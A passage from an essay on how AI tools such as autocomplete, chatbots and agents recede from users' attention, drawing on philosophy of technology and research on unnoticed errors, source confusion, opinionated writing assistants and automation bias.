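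The relaxed user also depends on the system staying as accurate as it is. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1 to 5 per cent and she still catches a fifth of the errors. In 1,000 outputs, she will now catch 10 errors instead of 2 and miss 40 instead of 8. If she notices the increase, she may become more careful, as epistemic integration requires. But if none of the new errors show any sign of being wrong, she will still catch about 2 and have no reason to change.

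Vigilance would still help the user of the better system, because by catching 80 per cent of its errors she would let through 2 instead of 8. But preventing each error would take her more time than it would with the worse system. If careful checking adds five seconds to each suggestion, 1,000 suggestions take about 83 minutes longer. With the 1 per cent system, this prevents 6 errors, at nearly 14 minutes each. With the 5 per cent system, the same increase in vigilance prevents 30, at under 3 minutes each. Spending 14 minutes to prevent an error is well worth it if the error is a wrong dose of a drug, but not if it is a misplaced comma.

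## How autocomplete, chatbots and agents recede, and how their errors show

Wheeler's headset is imaginary, and real AI systems differ considerably in how easily they go unnoticed. Autocomplete suggests words while a person types. Chatbots reply when she addresses them. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may work for hours while she does something else. She can stop noticing any of them, but only autocomplete goes unnoticed in much the way a hammer does.

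### Suggestions inside the user's own sentence

A solicitor types "Further to our", and her program suggests "telephone conversation this morning" in grey. She presses a key and the words join her letter. She didn't have to turn away from the letter to ask for anything, and if this is the phrase she was about to write, she has just written it faster. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), which argues that AI challenges the keyboard's place in office work, describes the experienced typist much as Heidegger described the carpenter, as feeling the composition and not the keys. A good suggestion barely disturbs this absorption, but she has to read a poor one in order to reject it, so a program that often guesses badly will keep interrupting her.

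An autocomplete suggestion adds content to the user's work, whereas a hammer adds force to the carpenter's blow but doesn't affect where she puts the nail. Heersmink and colleagues contrast the word processor, which may check spelling and suggest words but leaves the writing to its user, with the chatbot, which can produce a whole essay from a one-line request. They describe this as a shift in computational agency from the person to the artifact. A writer who accepts suggestions is partway through this shift, since she approves every phrase but no longer composes all of them.

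Whether a writer catches a bad autocomplete suggestion depends largely on whether she had already decided what to write. Suppose she types "The tenant must give" and the program adds "two months' notice", when the lease requires three. If she had meant to write three months, she notices the mismatch without extra effort and stops. If she hadn't yet looked at the lease, she may carry on to the next clause, because the sentence is grammatical and sounds like a lease. A writer who hasn't decided what to say is also the one whose opinions biased suggestions might influence.

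### Talking to a machine

A chatbot's user does turn away from her letter to type a question and wait for the reply. Philosophers of technology often describe the difference in terms from Don Ihde, who founded postphenomenology, the study of how technologies shape what people perceive and do. Ihde aimed to "show what is invariable in the way humans experience their technologies" (quoted in Brey, 2000). He distinguished several relations between people and technologies and wrote them as small diagrams, in which an arrow points to whatever the person is directed at and brackets enclose things that work as a unit.

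- *Embodiment*: (human – technology) → world. The person acts or perceives through the technology. An online course on FutureLearn gives the example of a phone, since callers speak to each other through it and don't speak to the phone.
- *Hermeneutic*: human → (technology – world). The person reads what the technology shows about the world, as a doctor reads a brain scan or a treasure hunter interprets the beep of a metal detector.
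- *Alterity*: human → technology (– world). The person deals with the technology itself, as though it were another being.

Using a hammer or a cane is an embodiment relation. Using inline suggestions comes close to one, but it also has a hermeneutic element because the writer has to read them. Talking to a chatbot looks like an alterity relation. Ihde called the partner in such a relation a quasi-other, whose otherness is "stronger than mere objectness" but weaker than that of an animal or a person.

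These distinctions lead to an objection to calling chatbots transparent in use at all. A person uses a transparent tool to get at something else, but she addresses a conversational partner directly, and it is hard to address someone without noticing them. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* draws this contrast between the keyboard and conversational AI, which it describes as something a person engages "with rather than through". Brey's account of embodiment also supports the objection. In that account, a person perceives the world through an embodied artifact and also has a bodily sense of its position and direction, as the cane user has of her cane, but nobody has such a sense of a chatbot.

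The objection succeeds against the claim that people embody chatbots as they embody canes, but it doesn't show that a conversational partner always holds the speaker's attention. Two engineers arguing about a bridge may think about the bridge for an hour and hardly at all about each other. If one starts to talk nonsense, the second will suddenly wonder whether the first is tired or has misread the drawings. Partners in conversation can therefore recede by directing attention to a shared subject, without becoming part of each other's bodies.

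A person's relation to AI also changes with how they use it. According to *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026), each exchange with a language model determines what the computer is at that moment, such as a calculator, a collaborator or a messenger. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 per cent of 240 hardly treats it as a partner, but she may when she asks it ten minutes later whether to leave her job. Philosophers have so far placed AI in more than one of Ihde's categories for this reason. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) cites some who regard it as a hermeneutic partner and others who think its interfaces allow a quasi-embodied relation.

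### A fluent partner

Heersmink and colleagues consider chatbots transparent, though they accept that chatbots seem like someone. These views are compatible because "transparent" describes the interface, which recedes with practice, and the sentences, which take no effort to understand. The system that produces the sentences can still seem like a quasi-other.

Heersmink and colleagues based their account on ChatGPT and Bard as they were in 2023. ChatGPT's answers appeared word by word, almost as if somebody were typing, and Bard's came all at once after a pause that could feel like thinking. Both systems used "I". Newer systems have since replaced both, but users still type into a box and get a reply in ordinary sentences. A beginner may notice the text bar, the scroll bar and the thumbs-up icon, but she stops noticing them with practice. If an answer is too technical, she can ask for a simpler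 one. Heersmink and colleagues call the result conversational or interactional flow, in which the user asks one question after another, loses track of time and thinks only about the subject.

People vary in how far they see a chatbot as a person. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who worked on Google's language model LaMDA, became convinced that it was conscious, while other users project no human qualities onto chatbots. Heersmink and colleagues think that Lemoine was wrong, but that it is hard not to anthropomorphise these systems to some extent.

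Flow and the impression of having a partner can together make users trust a chatbot more than it deserves. Heersmink and colleagues explain this with the philosophy of testimony, which asks when people are justified in believing what others tell them. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept any intelligible statement presented as true unless she has a reason to doubt it, because intelligible speech normally comes from a rational source. His opponents, called reductionists, require some positive reason to believe the speaker. A chatbot's answer easily passes Burge's test because it is intelligible. It may also seem to pass the reductionists' test, because people often take a confident, articulate and consistent manner as a reason to believe a speaker. Heersmink and colleagues argue that the answer only looks like testimony. It comes from a statistical computation, and users should judge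 it by that computation's reliability.

*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) defends the view that talking with a chatbot is a genuine conversation, even if the system has no subjective understanding. *Transforming Agency* (2024) denies that a chatbot is a real agent, but holds that people act as if it were one, which makes the conversational experience real in a sense. The dispute matters less for trust than it might seem, because even in a real conversation, a well-spoken person can get historical dates wrong.

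There is little evidence for the claim about trust. Heersmink and colleagues cite a review reporting that people trust chatbots more when the chatbots seem more human, but they only suggest the effect of flow and report no experiment on it. They also don't separate the effect of flow from that of seeming human. A talking robot that keeps mishearing its user may seem very human but have no flow, while a search box has flow without seeming human. An experiment that varied the two independently could show which makes people less careful.

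The distinction affects what designers should do. In Wheeler's argument, the headset's wearer doesn't examine its verdicts because she doesn't notice the device. A chatbot's user may notice it constantly and still believe it, for the same reasons she would believe a fluent stranger. Heersmink and colleagues expect that a human face and voice would make a chatbot seem even more human. It would also be more noticeable, yet its user might check it less. Heersmink and colleagues recommend that developers make clear to users that they are dealing with an instrument. They also cite Wheeler in support of making chatbots less transparent in use, for instance by linking claims to sources or displaying how likely an answer is to be right. They accept that this will reduce flow somewhat, which a chatbot also needs to work well.

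### An agent that is out of the room

Suppose a buyer for a restaurant chain asks an agent to compare the prices of 400 suppliers, then goes to a meeting. She doesn't think about the agent for the next two hours. It is absent, like a colleague doing the job in another city, and it would be misleading to call it transparent. A carpenter stays in contact with her work through the hammer, so she sees the nail begin to lean and corrects her next blow. The buyer perceives nothing of the price comparison through the agent.

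Ihde also described background relations, in which a technology such as central heating shapes a person's surroundings while she pays it no attention. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* predicts that AI will move towards this kind of relation, changing from a partner people talk to into infrastructure they don't remark on. A filter that sorts the buyer's email all day fits Ihde's category well. The agent comparing suppliers fits it less well, because she gave it instructions as she would to a person and will later read its table as she would read a scan. Her relation with it changes during the task, and she has hardly any relation with it in the long middle part.

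Errors go unnoticed for a different reason when the user is absent than when the tool is transparent. Suppose the agent reads one group of prices as US dollars when they are in Canadian dollars. It ranks the suppliers on that basis, drafts a recommendation and delivers a table in which every total is consistent with the mistake. The buyer missed the misreading because she wasn't there when it happened, not because practice had dulled her attention, so a first-time user would have missed it too. A record of the agent's steps might contain the mistake, but reading every step would take much of the time she had hoped to save.

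The buyer has an obvious occasion to examine the table, because it arrives finished, when she is not in the middle of producing it. The writer with the grey suggestions passes dozens of them in a morning and has no such occasion for any of them. But to check the ranking, the buyer still needs to see which currency the agent assumed and where each price came from, and making the agent more conspicuous while it ran would not show her either.

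### Errors that do not interrupt

A loose hammer head stops a carpenter's work, but a chatbot's false answer may not interrupt its user, because she is attending to her question and the false answer still responds to it. In early March 2023, Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*, and it answered 1815, though Leonardo died in 1519. A reader who knows roughly when he lived will notice the error and experience a breakdown in Heidegger's sense. The chatbot becomes unready-to-hand, and she begins to wonder why it gave that answer and perhaps whether its earlier answers were any better. Another reader accepts 1815 as easily as she would the right date and moves on to her next question.

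Heersmink and colleagues write that a person who doesn't already know about a topic cannot detect such errors. This is too strong, since they also report that all of the first ten results of a quick web search gave the right answer. As with the invented journal article, the uninformed reader could easily have checked but had no reason to.

A user can experience a breakdown without knowing the correct answer. A vague idea of the Renaissance is enough to reject 1815, but to reject 1530 she would have to know that Leonardo was dead by then. When Heersmink and colleagues repeated the question in July 2023, ChatGPT answered 1502. They treat this as a correction, although elsewhere they give 1503, the date Google displayed, as the correct answer. Hardly anyone would notice a difference of one year. What a user already knows therefore determines roughly how large an error must be before she notices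 it. If better models make fewer errors as large as three centuries, a larger share of their remaining errors will presumably be ones that only a specialist would notice without checking.

Some errors do cause a breakdown later, when the user acts on them. For example, a user who was given the wrong opening time for a museum may arrive to find the door locked. By then the conversation is over, and the user has missed the chance to correct the answer easily.

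### Voting deadlines and dates

Tests of chatbots before the American elections of November 2026 show that these errors persist in current systems. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit organisation, commissioned a study of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete searches. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 per cent of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. By the organisation's count, 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Few people know their state's rules on registration or postal votes by heart, so a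 voter is unlikely to notice a wrong deadline.

Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic had published its own test, in which two Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 per cent of the time when asked about the midterms. It took this as evidence that users were consistently getting current information. But the test measured how often the models searched, not whether they answered correctly, and the nonprofit may have tested different versions of Claude.

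A search can also lead a model to an unreliable page. In the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Such errors often came from websites that the chatbots cited, some of which seemed to be partly AI-generated. A voter who followed the link to check an answer might have found the same error there.

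*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports a separate test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. It found that 29 per cent of the answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12 per cent could have seriously misled voters. Twice, the chatbot Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November. A voter who remembers that American general elections fall on a Tuesday could catch the error with a calendar, but the wrong date is as easy to read as the right one. If she believes it, she will discover the mistake on Wednesday, when the polling station is closed.

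Some failures in the nonprofit's test were easier to notice. When its researchers asked in Spanish about voting, 32 per cent of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14 per cent for the same questions in English. Refusals serve Spanish-speaking voters poorly, but someone who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

Both organisations examined answers, not voters, so their percentages don't measure how many people believed the wrong ones. The figures can still help users who can't judge an individual answer. Heersmink and colleagues, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, compare such users with laypeople deciding whether to believe an expert. A layperson who can't follow the expert's argument can still consider the expert's track record, possible biases and standing among other experts. This is harder with chatbots because users can inspect so little about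 them, but a published error rate supplies part of the track record. Someone who knows that an assistant got a third of voting questions wrong has a reason to check its next answer about voting, however smoothly it reads.

### Researchers who knew what to look for

People who do know a subject can describe how they experience these errors. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) observed 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, in video sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The participants thought aloud while exploring the literature on a topic near their own. They used an AI tool of their choice, then Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which uses language models to summarise and compare papers.

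Seven of the 15 raised the problem of false or unsupported output, and Gautam and Choi report that they were troubled less by the inaccuracy than by the fluent, assertive form that hid a lack of substance. Sometimes a tool summarised a finding correctly but credited it to the wrong paper. Sometimes it mixed inaccuracies with valid citations, so a reader had to check each one to tell them apart. A neuroscience student described a subtler failure, in which a real citation had no connection with the point it was supposed to support. Looking up the title would expose the invented article on the extended mind, but not this error, because the paper exists. The reader would have to know what the paper was about to notice the mismatch.

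The participants showed little of the unwarranted trust that Heersmink and colleagues fear. Eight repeatedly checked names, years and citations by hand, sometimes the same item more than once. Ten used AI only for tasks where mistakes would matter little. Several had caught a tool inventing something, and a single such discovery seems to have made them doubt later output of the same kind, as Heersmink and colleagues would expect after a breakdown. This caution took up a good part of the time that the tools were supposed to save.

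All of them also relied on signs of credibility that they had learned before using AI, such as recognising an author as a leading figure in the field. Newcomers know fewer of these signs. A professor who studies misinformation remarked that students "would never know the applicability of information" that the tools gave them. This fits the *Mona Lisa* example, but it is an experienced researcher's opinion, not a test of what students notice.

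The method probably made the participants look more careful than they usually are. They had to comment aloud on AI summaries, and one of their tasks was to evaluate such summaries, so they were already reading critically. They may read the same summaries differently at their desks with a deadline an hour away. Gautam and Choi also had no count of the errors in the output, only the participants' remarks, so a false sentence that all 15 accepted would not have shown up in their results.

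## Losing track of what the AI contributed

The researchers Gautam and Choi observed could check the AI's output partly because they knew which sentences it had written. But a user can lose track of this. Suppose the solicitor has accepted the program's "two months' notice" instead of three. She may distrust the program's figures and make it a rule to look them up, but she has no particular reason to look this one up if she thinks it is her own.

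The solicitor might press the key without noticing that the program chose "two". She might notice at the time but believe a week later that she took the figure from the lease. Or she might remember exactly which words the program supplied but not realise that it influenced her, for example by leading her to mention a late payment that she hadn't meant to raise. Psychologists use the term "source confusion" for a mistake about where an idea or memory came from. The second case is source confusion, but the third is not, because she remembers correctly who wrote what.

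All of this could happen with a tool that is hard to use as well as an easy one. To support the case against assistants that go unnoticed, experiments would have to show that people lose track more often as a tool becomes easier to use, but most of the relevant experiments compare people who used an easy tool with people who used none.

### Search engines and the feeling of having known

Psychologists studied this problem with search engines before chatbots were common. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments in which people who had searched the internet for explanations then overrated their own knowledge, even of unrelated subjects. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content seen, and even when a search found nothing, so the participants can't simply have been reporting what they had just learned.

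According to NPR's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015), Fisher thought that people count online knowledge as their own partly because looking it up takes so little effort and never forces them to admit ignorance and ask for help. A later comparison fits this explanation poorly. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching. Reading a page that someone else has found takes even less effort, yet it inflated confidence less. Perhaps the searchers took some credit for finding the page.

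In his doctoral dissertation, *One with the Cloud*, Adrian Ward (2013) tested the role of speed. He had 118 people answer ten trivia questions without Google, with Google, or with an imitation of Google that held back its results for 25 seconds. He chose that delay because people in a pilot study took about 21 seconds on average to answer such questions unaided. The participants then rated their own thinking, memory and ability to find information, and predicted their score on a second quiz they would take without help.

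People who used ordinary Google rated themselves more highly than those who used the slow version (*p* = 0.009) and predicted higher scores (*p* = 0.019). The slow group did not differ reliably from people who had no search engine. This suggests that speed matters, but the two Google groups also had different instructions. Ward told only the slow group to keep trying to think of the answer while they waited. Without that instruction, they might have spent the 25-second wait thinking about something else.

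*People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes one of eight experiments from a 2021 paper by Ward, in which some participants had to write down an answer before they consulted Google. Afterwards, they were less confident in their abilities than people who simply searched, and they expected to know less on a future test. The search itself was as fast as ever, so finding out what they knew before they saw the right answer seems to have mattered more than waiting. A fast search engine makes that step easy to skip but doesn't prevent people from taking it.

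The effect also depended on how difficult the questions were. In another of the dissertation's experiments, people who used Google for moderately difficult questions rated their memory at 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for people who answered without it. There was no reliable difference for easy or hard questions. Ward explains that a moderately difficult question often makes people feel they know the answer even though they can't produce it, so when Google supplies it, they think they knew it all along, whereas a hard question doesn't give them that feeling. But people who had looked up the answers to hard questions still predicted higher scores on the next quiz than people who hadn't, so they seem to have misjudged their own knowledge even when they had little reason to think the answers were theirs.

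The mistake can persist even after people have evidence against it. In one of the 2021 experiments, participants saw the correct answers to the first quiz before they made their predictions. Those who had used Google still expected to do better on the second quiz, but did no better than the others.

These results concern people's general confidence, and someone can overrate her memory while still knowing that she looked up a particular date. Ward tested source confusion more directly. He had people answer 50 questions from their own knowledge, with Google or with Wikipedia, then showed them 70 questions, 20 of them new, and asked which they had answered themselves and which with the internet. The Google users were less accurate than the Wikipedia users and more often credited themselves with answers they had found online. "We're seeing that people even forget that they Googled a question,"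 Ward says in *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an article from his business school, Texas McCombs.

Both tools gave the same answers, but a Wikipedia page surrounds the answer with other text. Wikipedia users therefore had to read more, and they also had more to remember the page by. If the extra reading helped them, the Google users were confused because getting the answer was so easy. But if the surrounding text helped, a tool could be as quick as Google and still give users something to remember it by.

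### Who had the idea, a week later

A chatbot can supply both an idea and the sentence that expresses it, so its user may have to remember the source of each. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 184 people, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Participants came up with five ideas, each one to three words long, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They later wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot in a sidebar for half the ideas and half the sentences.

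About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had not written. When they remembered working on one, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and likewise for the sentence. Fewer than one in ten had guessed beforehand that the study was about memory. The researchers' statistical model gives these rates of correct answers:

| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
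|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written it up, people did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was, mostly claiming it as their own. Their confidence still averaged 80 out of 100 in this condition, and their more confident answers were slightly less likely to be right. People also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with about a third of the ideas they had thought of themselves but had let it write up.

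The pattern suggests that people judged whose idea it was by the wording of the sentence. The test showed them the sentence again but not the idea, and 58 per cent said writing style had sometimes helped them decide. A participant who recognised her own prose would naturally conclude the idea was hers too. This is a problem for anyone who uses AI to find arguments and then writes the text herself. She may think this is the more responsible way to use AI, but rewriting an AI's claim removes the best clue to where it came from.

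Some answers counted as errors may have been correct. In the AI condition, participants could paste text from the chatbot and delete parts of it, but could not type their own. Someone who already had an idea had to get the chatbot to produce it, and if she later called it her own, the researchers counted her as wrong. This can't explain most of the result, however, because the same restriction applied to the ideas that the AI also wrote up, and people were right about 79 per cent of those.

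The participants also almost certainly noticed the AI at the time, because they had to ask it for something, read the reply and copy and paste the text. They knew the source that day but forgot it within a week, so people can lose track of what an AI contributed even when they noticed using it. Zindulka and colleagues expect that suggestions appearing directly in a document would be harder to tell apart from one's own words, but they did not test such suggestions.

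They base this expectation on the source monitoring framework, a theory that memories don't record their source, so people infer it from details such as what the thing looked like, where they were and how hard they had to think. Writers who copy text from a sidebar can at least remember where it was on the screen and the act of copying it. A grey phrase that turns black when the writer presses a key soon looks like the text around it. The theory makes it plausible that ease of use worsens the confusion, and an experiment that gave the same suggestions in a sidebar and in the text could test this.

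Zindulka and colleagues mention that a court may ask lawyers, sometimes months after a filing, which parts of it came from AI. A lawyer who kept no record would have to rely on her memory, which could be wrong. She might also trust a paragraph too much because she mistakenly believes she worked it out herself.

### Influence on writers who see the suggestions

A writer who knows which words the AI supplied may still not know how it affected the rest of the text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. Its suggestions appeared in grey about a second and a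 half after the writer paused.

People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The writers' opinions also shifted: in a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, against 35 per cent of those without an assistant. These shifts were small by the usual standards of psychology, at about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction.

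Few writers noticed the slant. Ten per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed, said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. The experiment shows that an easy tool can influence people unnoticed, but not that its ease was responsible, because the comparison group had no tool. Jakesch and colleagues looked for signs that people had accepted suggestions out of convenience. Writers who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant's opinion more closely than those who took four to six minutes, though the slower writers still followed it. But the writers chose their own pace, and the faster ones may have cared less about the subject to begin with.

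Sterling Williams-Ceci, working with Jakesch and several of the same colleagues, compared how autocomplete and a list of the AI's arguments affected people's opinions. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first of two experiments wrote about standardised tests in education. Some had autocomplete that favoured the tests, some read the list before they began, and some had neither. Autocomplete moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with no assistance, a stronger effect than the list had.

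The list contained the same arguments, so the information alone does not account for the difference. Unlike the list, autocomplete presents arguments one at a time, while the writer is deciding what to say, and suggests them as text for her own essay. Any of these features might explain its greater effect. About 30 per cent of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too, so the ease of accepting text with a keypress can't be the whole explanation.

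The second experiment tested whether knowing about the bias helps. Its 1,097 participants, who had given their opinions weeks earlier, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some of them before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift.

The result leaves open whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better, since a general warning doesn't identify which thoughts a writer should re-examine. It does show that people can know an assistant is biased and still be unable to correct for it, so simply making people aware of the AI may not solve the problem.

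Neither experiment establishes the mechanism. One possible explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. A writer who rereads her essay in favour of standardised tests may conclude that she favours them, even though a program suggested half of the essay. This would be a kind of source confusion, since she would be treating the program's words as evidence of what she thinks. Alternatively, people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the suggested arguments may be the ones that come to mind when the survey begins.

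For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session to help them recall what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of writing. Suggestions often arrived before writers had finished working out their own ideas, and the writers then developed the suggested ones. A topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly.

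The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but the assistant had helped to choose the subject of the essay they were editing. Similarly, the solicitor could confirm that every sentence about the late payment was true without asking whether the payment belonged in the letter.

Unlike Wheeler's headset, the suggestions took up much of the writers' attention. The writers noticed the suggestions but missed the effect on their own thinking. A less intrusive assistant, which waited until a writer had finished a paragraph, might even have influenced her less.

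The same few researchers worked on all three studies of influence, and they deliberately slanted the models to make any effect easier to detect. The results show what a biased assistant can do, but they don't measure how much an ordinary one influences its users. An opinion about social media also can't be wrong in the way a notice period can. Someone who changes her mind after reading a good argument has not made a mistake, though she has reason to want to know that she read only one side.

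### Forgetting which person said it

People forgot where their ideas came from before they had computers. Zindulka and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying an experimenter's solutions, and later confused many of their own solutions with the copied ones. People in group brainstorming unknowingly claim one another's ideas, and programmers often believe they wrote code that they copied from a website. If we tolerate this confusion among colleagues, it may seem unfair to object when the ideas come from software.

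None of the experiments described here compared an AI with a human partner, so they don't show that AI makes the confusion worse, but Ward gives a reason why it might. Asking a friend means finding her, explaining the question and waiting while she hesitates, which all helps one remember later that the answer came from her. Using a search engine leaves far less to remember. On this reasoning, a long conversation with a chatbot should be easier to remember as a source than a phrase suggested in grey text while writing a letter.

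Confusing sources also does more harm when a source's errors are hard to spot. A reader can reject a plainly absurd answer, such as a date of 1815 for the *Mona Lisa*, whoever supplied it. When an error is not obvious, knowing where the answer came from may be the only reason to doubt it. A chatbot's published error rate, for example, may give a voter reason to doubt everything it told her about voting, but she can act on that only if she remembers which information came from the chatbot. If it told her the registration deadline and she thinks she knows the date from the last election, she will not look it up again.

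The same would be true if she discovered that a friend had been careless with dates. But the friend may remember the conversation and call to correct the mistake, and may have hesitated at the time, which would have been a warning. Zindulka and colleagues point out that someone writing with AI has no partner who might independently remember who contributed what. Software can compensate by keeping a record, and a saved chat is more exact than anyone's memory, but a suggestion accepted into a letter may leave no record.

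A user who has lost track of which parts the AI wrote can still check everything. The solicitor who compares each figure in her letter with the lease will catch the mistaken "two months" whether she or the program wrote it, and will also catch her own slips. This takes longer than checking only the program's figures, and in a long document she may not have the time. Knowing which figures came from the program would let her check selectively, though she might still accept them unchecked.

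## Whether easier use means less checking

A solicitor who knows which figures her program supplied may still send the letter without checking them. The case against assistants that go unnoticed assumes that people check an AI's output less the more smoothly it fits into their work, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose two solicitors use the same program, which makes the same mistakes for both. One sees its suggestions in grey inside her letter, while the other has to open a separate window and copy them across. If the assumption is true, the first solicitor will check fewer figures against the lease.

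Everyday experience can't settle this, because a program that becomes easier to use often becomes more accurate too, and its users meanwhile gain practice. If a solicitor checks less after a year, ease may have nothing to do with it:

- The program has usually been right, so she is justified in trusting it more.
- She has grown used to it, and would have relaxed with a clumsy program too.
- She has more letters to write and less time for each.
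- Errors have become so rare that she no longer expects them.
- She can't check the figures, because she doesn't have the lease or can't interpret it.

Studies also differ in what they measure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance (roughly, whether people doubted the AI, checked it or followed it). Several measured only reliance. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept wrong AI output that they could have rejected. But someone may follow a wrong answer after checking it badly, or reject it on a hunch without checking, so researchers cannot tell from overreliance how much people checked.

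### Automation bias

Psychologists studied how people supervise automatic systems decades before chatbots existed, often with cockpits and control rooms in mind. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on two related failures. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automatic system, as when an operator doesn't notice that a gauge has frozen. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automatic aid instead of examining the situation oneself. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a warning system falsely signals a fire, or miss a real fire because the system gives no warning.

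Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. This supports part of the claim, since operators will tend to shift their attention from a system that needs no input to tasks that do. But it equally supports the explanation that operators lack time, because these operators had too much to attend to.

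Features other than ease of use also affect how well people monitor a system. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the standard findings, including the effects of task complexity and of how much a system's reliability varies. People tend to monitor a system less closely when its reliability is constant. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, automating more of a job brings greater benefits when the automation works and more trouble when it fails. A tool that is easy to use may have all of these features.

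The same bias appears in medicine. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The radiologists had the images and the training to interpret them, so inability to check does not explain the drop well. But the experiment varied whether the advice was right, not how easily the radiologists received it. In another study from the same year, by contrast, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and on average gained nothing from them.

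### What users report, and what they do in conversations

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those asked about checking, about three quarters said they checked its output at least some of the time, for instance by comparing it with other online sources. That group could include both people who check every medical claim and people who once looked up a film, and people may also overstate how careful they are.

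In the survey, people very familiar with generative AI had about 2.3 times higher odds of trusting its results than people who did not know it, but also about 2.6 times higher odds of saying that it often makes mistakes. This suggests that familiarity does not simply make people credulous. Experienced users may trust AI for some purposes and distrust it for others, which a single question about trust would not reveal.

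Checking also helps less than one might hope. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Although 87 per cent used the tools at least once, participants still relied too much on the chatbot. Some asked the chatbot itself to confirm its answer, and those who opened more pages from other sources were no more accurate. Merely counting checks would therefore have made these participants seem more careful than they were.

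Margondai and colleagues report a 2025 survey by Lee and others in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. According to Kelley and colleagues, the workers also said that a lack of time kept them from thinking critically.

This survey measured confidence in AI rather than ease of use, though people often take it as evidence that AI makes people careless. A worker might be confident because the AI has done the same routine task well fifty times, and she would then be right to think about it less. The survey also can't show whether confidence reduced the thinking, because people who think little about a task may see fewer of the AI's mistakes and so remain confident.

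Records of conversations avoid the problem of self-report. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used AI classifiers to look for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about an eighth of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations gave more direction. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the result over several exchanges. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

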